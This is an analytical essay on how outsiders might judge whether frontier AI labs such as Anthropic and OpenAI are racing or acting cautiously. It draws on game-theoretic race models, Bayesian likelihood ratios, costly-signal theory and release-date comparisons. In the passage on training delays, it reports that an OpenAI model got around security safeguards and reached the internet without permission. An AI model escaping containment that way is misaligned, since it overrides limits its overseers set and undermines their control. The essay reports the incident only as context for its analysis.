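# Observable indicators that distinguish a racing AI lab from a cautious one

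## What separates a racing lab from a cautious one, and how could conduct show it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading ones. Training such a model takes enormous computing power (compute), which the labs pay for with investors' money and by selling access to their models. When a lab releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, the tests the lab ran and the safeguards in place. A lab may also have a safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous capabilities to the precautions they require. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

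Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), it has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading developers. It also builds some of the most capable models in the world. Its defenders and critics accept both facts but disagree about how they fit together.

A cautious lab, as the term is used here, practises safety-motivated frontier presence. It builds frontier models to study and reduce their risks and to influence rivals and rules, and it gives up speed when safety requires it. A racing lab lets rivals' progress set the pace of development and release, at the expense of precautions it would otherwise take. Either description could fit the company, and the same is true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A cautious lab is defined partly by its motives, which are hard to see from outside, but outsiders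 may be able to check whether it gives up speed.

### The case for building at the frontier

The first account goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where the main claim is that some safety research can only happen on the largest models. The most serious problems may not appear until systems come close to human ability. Some safety methods work only with capable models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their claims. Researchers also need to see how well a method works as models grow, because they are worried about future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it, which requires a large model to study. On this view, renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers need control of a model to look inside it or retrain it.

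Anthropic acknowledged that this carried risks. It wrote that safety research must not end up speeding the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Which concern should take priority depends on how hard the safety problem is, and Anthropic described a range of scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are nearly sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a great deal of focused work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to show this and sound the alarm. In a "near-pessimistic" world, Anthropic wrote, the right course might be to halt AI progress while safety research catches up. It said it should always act as if it might be in such a world unless it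 had sufficient evidence otherwise.

That demanding standard implies that the lab would stop under some conditions, but the essay did not specify them, leaving that to commitments Anthropic planned to publish later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restates the case for the company's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that they come under pressure to match its responsible practices because good recruits prefer them. He describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice had won them over, and says those companies almost always became more interested in it after a few candidates did so. He says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build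 safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

Under the 2023 argument, a lab has to be near the frontier, but it could be in second or third place, and a lab that kept overtaking everyone would need a further justification. Amodei gives one in the 2026 argument. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, and he concedes in the same sentence that being ahead accelerates the field. A lab at the very front now fits the cautious account well, though it fit poorly before. Amodei may be right about the mechanism, but because the cautious account now fits more kinds of conduct, any particular conduct is weaker evidence for it.

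### The case that the same conduct is racing

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake, while those at Anthropic understand it well and are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no one else will act responsibly and they must do it themselves.

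This is a better argument than the charge of hypocrisy. Coxon accepts that the sincerity is real but says it makes no difference, or makes things worse, because people who are sure they are the responsible ones have a reason to hurry.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected that month's other statements from inside the labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote in support of Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said nobody at the company yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. These statements show that senior people think the danger is real and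 the solutions unfinished, but they are weaker evidence about whether the labs are racing. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and Pachocki called the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd. Coxon does allege racing, but his thread describes attitudes and priorities and doesn't name any test that either lab skipped to beat the other.

Other critics focus on incentives. In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak complained that the essay never discusses what founders, funders, employees or the company itself stand to gain. He wrote that all of them will face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they will resist it needs extended justification. Ben Thompson (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. A firm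 that thinks the world is safer when it wins can justify almost any competitive move as a safety measure.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) tried to infer Anthropic's plan from its conduct. CA23's interpretation is that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can still control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then resume development. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed but lists serious points in its favour, including that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If CA23 is right about the plan, labs are harder to judge by their conduct, because a lab that intends to pause later looks the same, until it pauses, as one that intends only to race.

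It's also possible that no single label fits. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, and faults it for other acts he finds deeply disappointing. He adds that a lab can be the best available and still not good enough. A lab could fall short of that standard without racing. Conduct is more likely to show whether rivals set a lab's pace, which is a narrower question.

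### Why the two look alike

A lab that wants only to do safety research on frontier models still needs a frontier model, and must keep replacing it as rivals build better ones. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the computation going into the largest models had grown tenfold a year in the 2010s, and it guessed that this would increase another thousandfold over the following five years. Charity will not pay for that much compute, so the lab needs customers. Customers leave for better models, so the lab must release good ones often. If it also wants to influence rivals and legislators, it needs to be big enough for them to care.

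Cautious and racing labs both build large models, spend heavily and release models frequently, though the racing lab does so for more familiar reasons. This behaviour therefore doesn't show that a lab is racing. Much of the evidence for caution is also ambiguous. A lab may make frightening public statements about AI because it believes them or because it wants its product to sound all-powerful, which is how some sceptics interpret them, as Fortune notes. Publishing safety research is a cautious lab's purpose, but the research is also useful to a company whose customers want reliable software.

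A racing lab and a cautious one behave differently when safety would slow them down. Anthropic has said that it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Outsiders can test its conduct against that statement, provided they can find occasions when the two really were in tension. Such conflicts probably don't arise in most weeks at a lab.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why a lab that fears disaster would still cut precautions. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Precautions slow a team down, so cutting them raises its chance of finishing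 first. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Every team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it ranges from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team was going to win anyway, which it would do with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, and that happens at

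s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that fraction reaches 1. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team settles at a safety level of one half, and disaster is as likely as not. No team wants this outcome. Each is making its best reply to the others.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability and in which everybody knows everybody's. At μ = 1 their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

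| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More competitors generally increase the danger here, and less enmity between them greatly reduces it. Extra teams can reduce the danger only if each knows just its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. This is a slight drawback of having labs publish detailed capability results, since rivals can use them to see how close they are.

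In the model, when capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. At enmity 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and drops to 0.1 if the rival closes the gap to 0.1. A racing lab would therefore reduce its precautions as a rival approaches, while a cautious lab would base them on how dangerous its AI model is. On CA23's reading, Anthropic will spend its lead on alignment, so its precautions would also depend on the size of that lead, which CA23 expects to be under a month.

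The payoffs also explain Coxon's point about sincerity. Armstrong and colleagues did not model a team that distrusts its rivals' precautions, but their setup extends to it easily. Suppose a team has no enmity and would be perfectly happy for a rival to succeed. If it would run at safety 0.8 and believes the rival would run at 0.2, winning is still worth 0.6 to it. Distrust of a rival's caution therefore motivates a team to race just as well as enmity does. Amodei's essay contains both motives. He worries about AI built carelessly, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build it first.

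The model is crude because it assumes one race, one winner, and a unit of speed lost for every unit of safety. Amodei's Race to the Top in effect contradicts that last assumption, because a lab that attracts better staff by being careful regains some of the lost speed. Finding out whether this effect is large enough to change the result would take evidence from outside the model.

### How much an observation is worth

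Anthropic's motto in 2023 was "show, don't tell". The usual way to say how much a showing should count is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if the lab is cautious, divided by its probability if the lab is racing. Bayes' rule then says

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds are those of "cautious" against "racing". Conduct that has a ratio away from 1 is an indicator. Conduct with a ratio of 1 tells an outsider nothing, however impressive or alarming it seems, and large models, high spending and frequent releases all have ratios close to 1.

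If a cautious lab would delay a particular release with probability 0.6 and a racing lab with probability 0.2, a delay should triple an observer's odds that the lab is cautious. Observers who started with different odds will still disagree. Someone who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. A critic who started at 1 to 4 should move to 3 to 4, about 43%, and an admirer who started at 4 to 1 should move to 12 to 1, about 92%.

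The rule also applies when a lab releases a model without delay. If a cautious lab ships on time with probability 0.4 and a racing lab with probability 0.8, an on-time release has a likelihood ratio of one half for caution over racing. Someone who started at even odds should then put the probability that the lab is cautious at one third. It is inconsistent to count a delay in a lab's favour but ignore the absence of one.

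Circumstances can change a likelihood ratio a lot. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It also reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January, with no incident to prompt the delay, by Amodei's account. Almost any company would stop to fix the problem after an incident like OpenAI's, if only for fear of lawsuits. If the probability of stopping is 0.9 for a cautious lab and 0.7 for a racing one, the ratio is about 1.3, which is hardly worth recording. An unforced delay would be stronger evidence of caution but harder to verify, since outsiders can see the incident that explains OpenAI's delay but can't see when Anthropic would otherwise have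 begun.

Ratios multiply when the observations are independent, meaning that once we know which kind of lab it is, seeing one indicator makes the others no more or less likely. Five independent indicators with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 32, so even odds become 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. Several pieces of modest evidence can therefore be convincing together, but most mistakes are also likely to happen when combining them.

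Suppose a lab has too few chips to serve a new model to the public. It releases the model late and only to selected customers, and its testers use the extra month to test for longer. The lab also rations staff access and trains its next model on less compute, so that model is only a small step up from the last. An outsider would see five signs of caution, all produced by one shortage. If each sign alone favors caution by 2 to 1, five independent signs would favor it by 32 to 1, but five signs with a single cause favor it by only 2 to 1. Real cases will fall somewhere between. If the first sign has a ratio of 2 and each of the others, given those before it, has a ratio of only 1.2, the total is about 4 to 1.

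These numbers are all judgements, because there are only a few frontier labs and nobody has a set of labs already sorted into cautious and racing from which to count frequencies. Two reasonable people could differ by a factor of two or more on any of these probabilities. Writing them down is still useful because the person doing it has to ask what a racing lab would have done in the same position.

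Conduct is also hard to judge because labs and their critics choose which decisions to cite. In October 2026, Amodei defended his company's record by citing, among other decisions, a four-month hold on its Mythos model and its refusal of business from firms under Chinese state control (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). These decisions may be good evidence, but a racing lab with years of decisions to choose from could also assemble a respectable list. Such a list is therefore quite likely to appear whether the lab is racing or cautious, so its existence does little to show which one the lab is. Critics' lists of broken promises have the same problem, since critics could probably compile one about a cautious lab too.

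### Signals that cost something

A high likelihood ratio requires conduct that a racing lab would find unattractive, and the standard way to get it is through sacrifice. The political scientist Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, states that nobody believes a private assurance from a party with a reason to bluff. A resolved party can distinguish itself by making a sacrifice that an unresolved party would be unlikely to make.

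For labs the condition looks like this. Let *C* be the cost of some act, such as a three-month delay. Let *R* be what the act is worth to a racing lab, which is mostly the reputation it buys, and *S* what it is worth to a cautious lab, which gets the reputation and also values the reduction in risk. The act separates the two when

R < C < S

If *R* is $200 million and *S* is $1 billion, a delay that costs $100 million doesn't distinguish the labs, because both will pay for it. A $500 million delay does, because only the cautious lab will pay, while a $2 billion delay is too expensive even for the cautious lab. A cautious lab may therefore decline an act because it costs too much, so a refusal is weaker evidence of racing than critics tend to assume.

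*R* isn't fixed. The more that recruits, customers and officials reward visible caution, the more a racing lab gains by displaying it, and the more a lab must sacrifice for an act to be evidence that it is cautious. If Amodei's Race to the Top works as he describes, rivals copy each responsible practice because it has become good for business. That would be excellent for safety, but outsiders could no longer use those practices to tell labs apart.

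CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if they back down or fail to follow through. It adopts Quek's four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does later.

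A lab ties its hands when it publishes a pause condition, a written statement of when it would stop or delay training or release. The lab loses nothing by publishing the condition but faces a penalty if it later breaks its word. The signal is only as strong as that penalty, which may be small, since Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026).

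A sunk cost is one that the sender of a signal bears immediately and cannot recover. CSET's examples include large investments in testing infrastructure. A lab that spends weeks of compute testing a model for dangerous abilities cannot get that compute back, whether it releases the model or shelves it.

Installment costs fall due over time, regardless of what happens. The delayed first release of Claude, Anthropic's model, is an example, since each month of delay meant another month of forgone revenue. Another is the embedded evaluators that Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with. These are outsiders with access like an employee's, and the company must accommodate them for as long as they stay. Quek points out that the sender may stop incurring some costs of this kind. A lab that promises a fixed share of compute to safety research could cut that share in next year's budget, so the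 promise may need tied hands to support it.

Reducible costs are ones the sender of a signal pays up front and can recover by following through. Someone who packs a suitcase during a quarrel makes it easier to leave, which makes the threat to leave more believable. CSET lists investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand, as an example. A lab that pays early for interpretability tools can meet a strict safety standard more cheaply later, which makes its promise to do so more credible. It may also recover the money by selling a more reliable product, but a racing lab would want that just as much.

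Real conduct usually mixes these. A publicly announced delay involves lost revenue and also the embarrassment of cutting it short.

Quek tested how people read such signals. In four experiments with 1,707 American adults, each participant read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and sent a signal costing it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable for all four kinds of signal. A cost of 2 did so only for reducible costs, which the sender can earn back. The setting is far from AI labs, and people can believe a signal that is false. If the pattern carries over, the small sacrifices that most convince the public are those the sender can earn back, which a self-interested lab would also find easiest to make.

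### Signals that a lab can fake

All of this assumes that the act really took place. Sarita Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, who studied how developers convey good intentions, asks of every signal how hard it is to send without doing the thing it stands for. She calls this fakeability. A lab can write a long system card after thin testing. It can announce a delay that unfinished engineering would have caused anyway. It can move a project from one budget heading to another and report more safety spending, with no lie involved, because the headings are vague: Anthropic itself recorded a dispute over whether training models on human feedback, which also makes them easier to sell, "really" was safety research. (It thought so.)

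Rosenstock warns that signals can also become less reliable once labs learn that outsiders track them. If commentators start ranking labs by days of testing, a lab can lengthen the testing period without running more tests. She also identifies a dilemma. Labs can send some signals without changing their behaviour, but a lab honest enough to send the ones that require sacrifice might not stay at the frontier for long.

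One way round this is to look at conduct that the lab did not intend as a message. Rosenstock and CSET both note that signals need not be deliberate. In the posts that Axios quoted, the New York legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while their lobbyists and trade associations work for the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Lobbying is harder to fake than an essay because a lab has little reason to stage it for safety-minded observers. But opposing a bill doesn't prove that a lab is racing, since a company can oppose a badly drafted bill in good faith, and Bores is a critic choosing his examples.

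An outsider can therefore ask of any conduct offered as evidence whether it is observable, whether it required a greater sacrifice than a racing lab would make, whether the lab could have faked it, and whether an ordinary business would have done the same for money. Anthropic's postponed pre-training is a promising case but a difficult one to judge. Outsiders can see the announcement but not the schedule it altered. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, without giving a figure to compare with the value of a reputation for caution. A lab that needed its chips elsewhere until January could have issued the same announcement. Amodei also made the announcement in an essay proposing legislation that would limit the pace of every frontier developer. A company near the front of the field might want that law for safety,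 or because it would make it harder for competitors to overtake it.

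## Does a lab time its releases to its rivals?

Release dates are public, unlike the training schedule that Anthropic says it has postponed, so anyone can compare labs' launches. Journalists often do, usually as evidence of a race. But most days in 2026 were close to some lab's launch, so two labs could release models around the same time by chance. The timing matters if launches are closer together than chance would predict, and it matters much more if a lab gave up testing to meet a release date.

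### Lag, position and moved dates

Release lag is the number of days between a rival's major release and the lab's next one. A racing lab's launches should cluster just after its rivals' launches, or just before ones it knows are coming. A cautious lab releases a model when the tests and safeguards are finished, so its lags should be more or less random.

Capability position is whether a new model is ahead of or behind the best model the public can already use. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, is a convenient measure of this. A racing lab will take the lead whenever it can. A lab acting on Anthropic's 2023 argument only needs to be close to the front, so its new models should often be level with the best public model or slightly behind it.

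An observer needs to measure both how soon a lab releases a model after a rival does and how capable that model is compared with the rival's. A lab that refuses to release anything stronger than what the public already has must wait for a rival to move and may then follow within days, so its lags look the same as those of a lab rushing to answer the rival. The observer can distinguish the two only by the capability of their models, since the waiting lab matches the rival's model while the rushing lab tries to beat it.

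A date shift is a change to a planned launch date after news from a rival. A racing lab would bring a launch forward when a rival does well, whether or not it had finished testing. A cautious lab would change a date because of its test results, usually to a later one. Date shifts are the best of these measures because they bear directly on what determines a lab's timing, but they are also the worst documented. Labs rarely announce dates in advance, so outsiders depend on leaks. Delays can also have other causes, such as regulation. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, found 68 cases of models arriving late or not at all in those markets, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation.

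### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose a lab's rivals make 24 major releases a year, on days that have nothing to do with the lab's plans. A rival release within two days of the lab's own must fall on one of five days. The chance that all 24 miss those five days is

(1 − 5/365)^24 ≈ 0.72

so about 28% of the lab's releases will fall within two days of a rival's by luck alone. A lab with eight releases a year should expect about two of these near-coincidences annually. Launches on exactly the same day are rarer, at about 6% per release, but the same lab still has a 41% chance of at least one in a year.

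Launch dates are more likely to coincide by chance when labs favor the same weekdays. Eight of the nine launch dates in the 2026 table below are Tuesdays or Thursdays. If every lab launched only on those two days, the chance of sharing a date with one of the 24 would rise from 6% to 21%, and the chance of launching within two days of one would rise from 28% to 37%.

The choice of rivals also affects how often releases appear to coincide. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese report on the speed of releases, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic, six from OpenAI, and at least 28 from ten leading Chinese developers between January 1 and September 22, 2026. Nearly half of Anthropic's launches would fall within two days of at least one of the other 34 releases by chance. Anyone using release lag as evidence should therefore name the rivals and the time window before looking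 at the dates.

Even if launches cluster more than chance predicts, ordinary commercial rivalry could be the reason. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that each choose when to release an AI model. The model improves with development time, more and more slowly, and becomes safer as it improves. Whoever releases first takes a share α of the market, which is more than half. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

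profit = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts future money, *v*(*q*(*t*)) is what a model of that quality is worth to customers, and *s* is the firm's market share. Both firms would like to wait for a better product, but each can gain by going just before the other, so they end up releasing together and early.

In Qi's numerical example, the first mover takes 70% of the market and time has arbitrary units. A firm with no rival releases at time 2.40, when its model has reached 91% of the best possible quality. Two competing firms release at 0.38, when quality is only 32%. If a tax makes both firms pay for all the harm their models cause, they release at 0.78, still much earlier than the socially best time of 2.64. So firms that fully counted the harm would also hurry and release close together, only somewhat later in development, and outsiders usually can't see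 when development began.

Qi's main example of clustering is November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models. Qi puts the span at six days, but it was twelve, from GPT-5.1 on November 12 to Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. That is still a tight cluster for four labs.

### Anthropic's move from following to leading

The best and oldest evidence of restraint in Anthropic's release record is its decision to hold back the first version of Claude. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company wrote that it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. CSET counts the delay as a costly signal because Anthropic gave up a chance to lead and let a rival go first.

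Self-interest could also explain the delay. Waiting may have looked like a small sacrifice, because Anthropic was a young company with no established product and nobody knew what a chatbot was worth until ChatGPT took off. Still, most start-ups in a race would have released the best model they had. If a cautious lab would have waited with probability 0.5 and a racing lab with probability 0.15, the delay has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of caution. This is evidence about Anthropic in 2022, when it was much smaller and under much less commercial pressure.

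Some people believed that this restraint was a policy. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled discussing scaling with Amodei in late October 2022 and coming away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only its "second-best" ones. He thought it would wait for somebody else to raise the public standard before catching up. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The first two generations of Claude were consistent with such a policy, and Branwen noted that Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

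In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and correctly presented it as an advance on the frontier. GovAI notes that Opus ranked highest on the Epoch index while users in the EU waited 71 days for the web version. People who had believed Anthropic's policy was to release only second-best models accused it of breaking its word.

The critics' main evidence is that many people had the same impression. Branwen and Moskovitz are very different people, and others reported hearing the same thing from Anthropic employees over several years. The belief was also useful to Anthropic, which wanted safety-minded staff and investors. If it was a misunderstanding, the company had plenty of time to correct it. Critics also complained that Anthropic did not explain the change when it came.

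However, nobody has produced a written promise to hold back. The closest published text is a remark that Anthropic did not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress, which leaves room for other considerations. Some employees said that holding back had been a strategic priority for a time but never a commitment. People who badly wanted one lab to be responsible may have mistaken a description of current plans for a promise.

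There is good public evidence of a widely shared impression, but little evidence of a promise. This matters less for the timing indicator than the intensity of the dispute suggests, because either way Anthropic went from following its rivals in 2023 to leading them in March 2024. A cautious lab might have made the same change for good reasons, but it would also have had reason to announce them. A private understanding was unlikely to last long, because in Qi's model a commitment changes release dates only if others can see a breach and punish it.

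The lead has changed often since then. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 led in coding on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers, while Google's Gemini 3 led most other categories. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks, Opus 4.5 matched or beat human experts 59.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 53.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 70.9% (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). By the summer of 2026 Anthropic seems to have been ahead. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

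Anthropic has mostly stopped letting rivals release first, apart from the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview that spring. Having the most capable model has also become a poor indicator of whether Anthropic is racing, since Amodei's Race to the Top gives a cautious lab a reason to lead. If Anthropic went back to releasing models weaker than its rivals' best, that would be evidence of caution, because a racing lab would have no reason to do so.

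### GPT-4o and the "code red"

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, Google I/O. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, cite unnamed sources who said OpenAI picked the date to draw attention away from Google's announcements. One source said safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked 20-hour days to finish. The teams asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change. The tests were not entirely complete at launch, though the preliminary finding was that the model was safe.

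A Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted, had already reported that OpenAI tested for a single week and planned a launch party before it had the results. In OpenAI's favour, it also reported that company leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The plan let OpenAI change what it launched without moving the date, which is a real precaution as long as the testers have time to find the problem.

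OpenAI denies that Google's schedule determined its own, saying that only its internal safety and readiness processes set release dates and that it did not cut corners. After the launch, a researcher found that GPT-4o might exceed the company's limit for persuasiveness, which OpenAI attributed to a flaw in the test. According to OpenAI's system card, more than 100 outsiders tested the model from early March to late June, so the week or so of compressed work was only part of the testing. But a member of the team responsible for the catastrophic-risk tests agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach.

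If the sources are right, the lab set its release date by a rival's calendar and testing suffered, which is close to the definition of racing. Suppose a racing lab would do this with probability 0.5 and a cautious lab with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio of cautious to racing would then be one fifth. But unnamed staff can be mistaken or resentful. If there is a 10% chance of such a story appearing about a lab that did no such thing, the ratio weakens to about one third, which would still lower an observer's probability that the lab is cautious from 50% to about 25%.

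The events of December 2025 are less clear. Google had released Gemini 3 in mid-November to wide praise. Fortune (2025) reported that on December 1 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was declaring a "code red" and would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been 97 days. Sun (2025) relayed a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it up to December 9. If that is correct, it is a schedule change of a kind outsiders rarely see.

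Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Other executives said that customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it existed before the memo. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but weaker evidence about the release date, because a company can bring forward a nearly finished model. The phrase "code red" may also deserve less attention than it got, because OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before to concentrate staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

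Racing, as defined here, also requires giving up precautions. Some employees reportedly asked for GPT-5.2 to launch later, but according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, they wanted time to improve the model, which need not mean making it safer. The December reports are therefore decent evidence that a rival influenced OpenAI's pace, but poor evidence that safety suffered.

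Release lag can also miss a rushed launch. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Kahn and colleagues were told that Altman overruled staff who thought it unready because he wanted to show investors during a funding round that OpenAI was still ahead. Two members of the board's safety committee said that the testing had been rigorous. If the staff account is right, competition hurried the launch even though no rival released anything that week.

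### The launches of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI launched flagship coding models on the same day, February 5, 2026 (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*, 2026). Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, put OpenAI's launch only minutes after Anthropic's, which is harder to explain as coincidence than a shared date. But if one lab did time its launch to the other's, it may have moved its announcement by only a few hours, which would not have reduced testing.

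The main general releases by the two companies up to late September were these:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Distance from the other lab's nearest launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Same day |
| April 16 | New Claude model | | 7 days |
| April 23 | | GPT-5.5 | 7 days |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | | 35 days |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | | 47 days |
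| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | | 41 days |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | | 2 days |
| September 3 | | GPT-6 Astra | 2 days |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Same day |

The April dates come from Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and most of the later ones come from 新智元. The table leaves out GPT-5.4 and models that only selected customers could use. Adding any other missing launch could only shorten the distances.

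Three of Anthropic's seven launch dates are within two days of an OpenAI launch. If OpenAI's six flagships had come out in random weeks, one such match would be typical, and three or more would occur about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, though people look for such patterns partly because the same-day launches were striking. The order is more interesting, because the dates fit OpenAI responding to Anthropic better than the reverse. OpenAI launched minutes after Anthropic in February, a week after it in April and two days after it in early September. Both launched on September 22, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) treated OpenAI's launch as the response.

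Release dates this close together don't show that OpenAI cut any tests to match a rival's timing. Nobody builds or tests a model like Astra in two days. OpenAI said it had delayed some development and release schedules before Astra and strengthened its security, according to Design Compass' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Astra*. A lab can hold a model back for weeks on safety grounds and then choose the exact day for publicity. The September 22 releases competed largely on price. Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than its predecessor, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI halved its prices. Releases that fall within days of each other are mostly evidence about marketing. A change in a release date matters for safety when it is long enough to have allowed another round of tests.

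Anthropic released a model every 46 days on average in the first half of the year and every 26 days in the second half, up to September 22. Competition could explain the faster pace, but so could better tools. The share of AI research and development work that Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Anthropic figures cited by 新智元. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and business, suggested that labs whose models help build their successors should release faster and faster. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) followed up on this by plotting release dates, and found that two labs were accelerating and three were not. A lab with faster tools would release more often even if it ignored its rivals. It could also use some of the saved time for longer tests, and a lab that used all of it for extra releases would look more like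 a racing one.

### Is frequent release cautious in itself?

If frequent launches are taken as a sign of racing, labs can reply that releasing often makes each model only a little better than the last, so people and governments can adapt in small steps instead of facing one large leap. OpenAI has long defended its approach this way, calling it iterative deployment.

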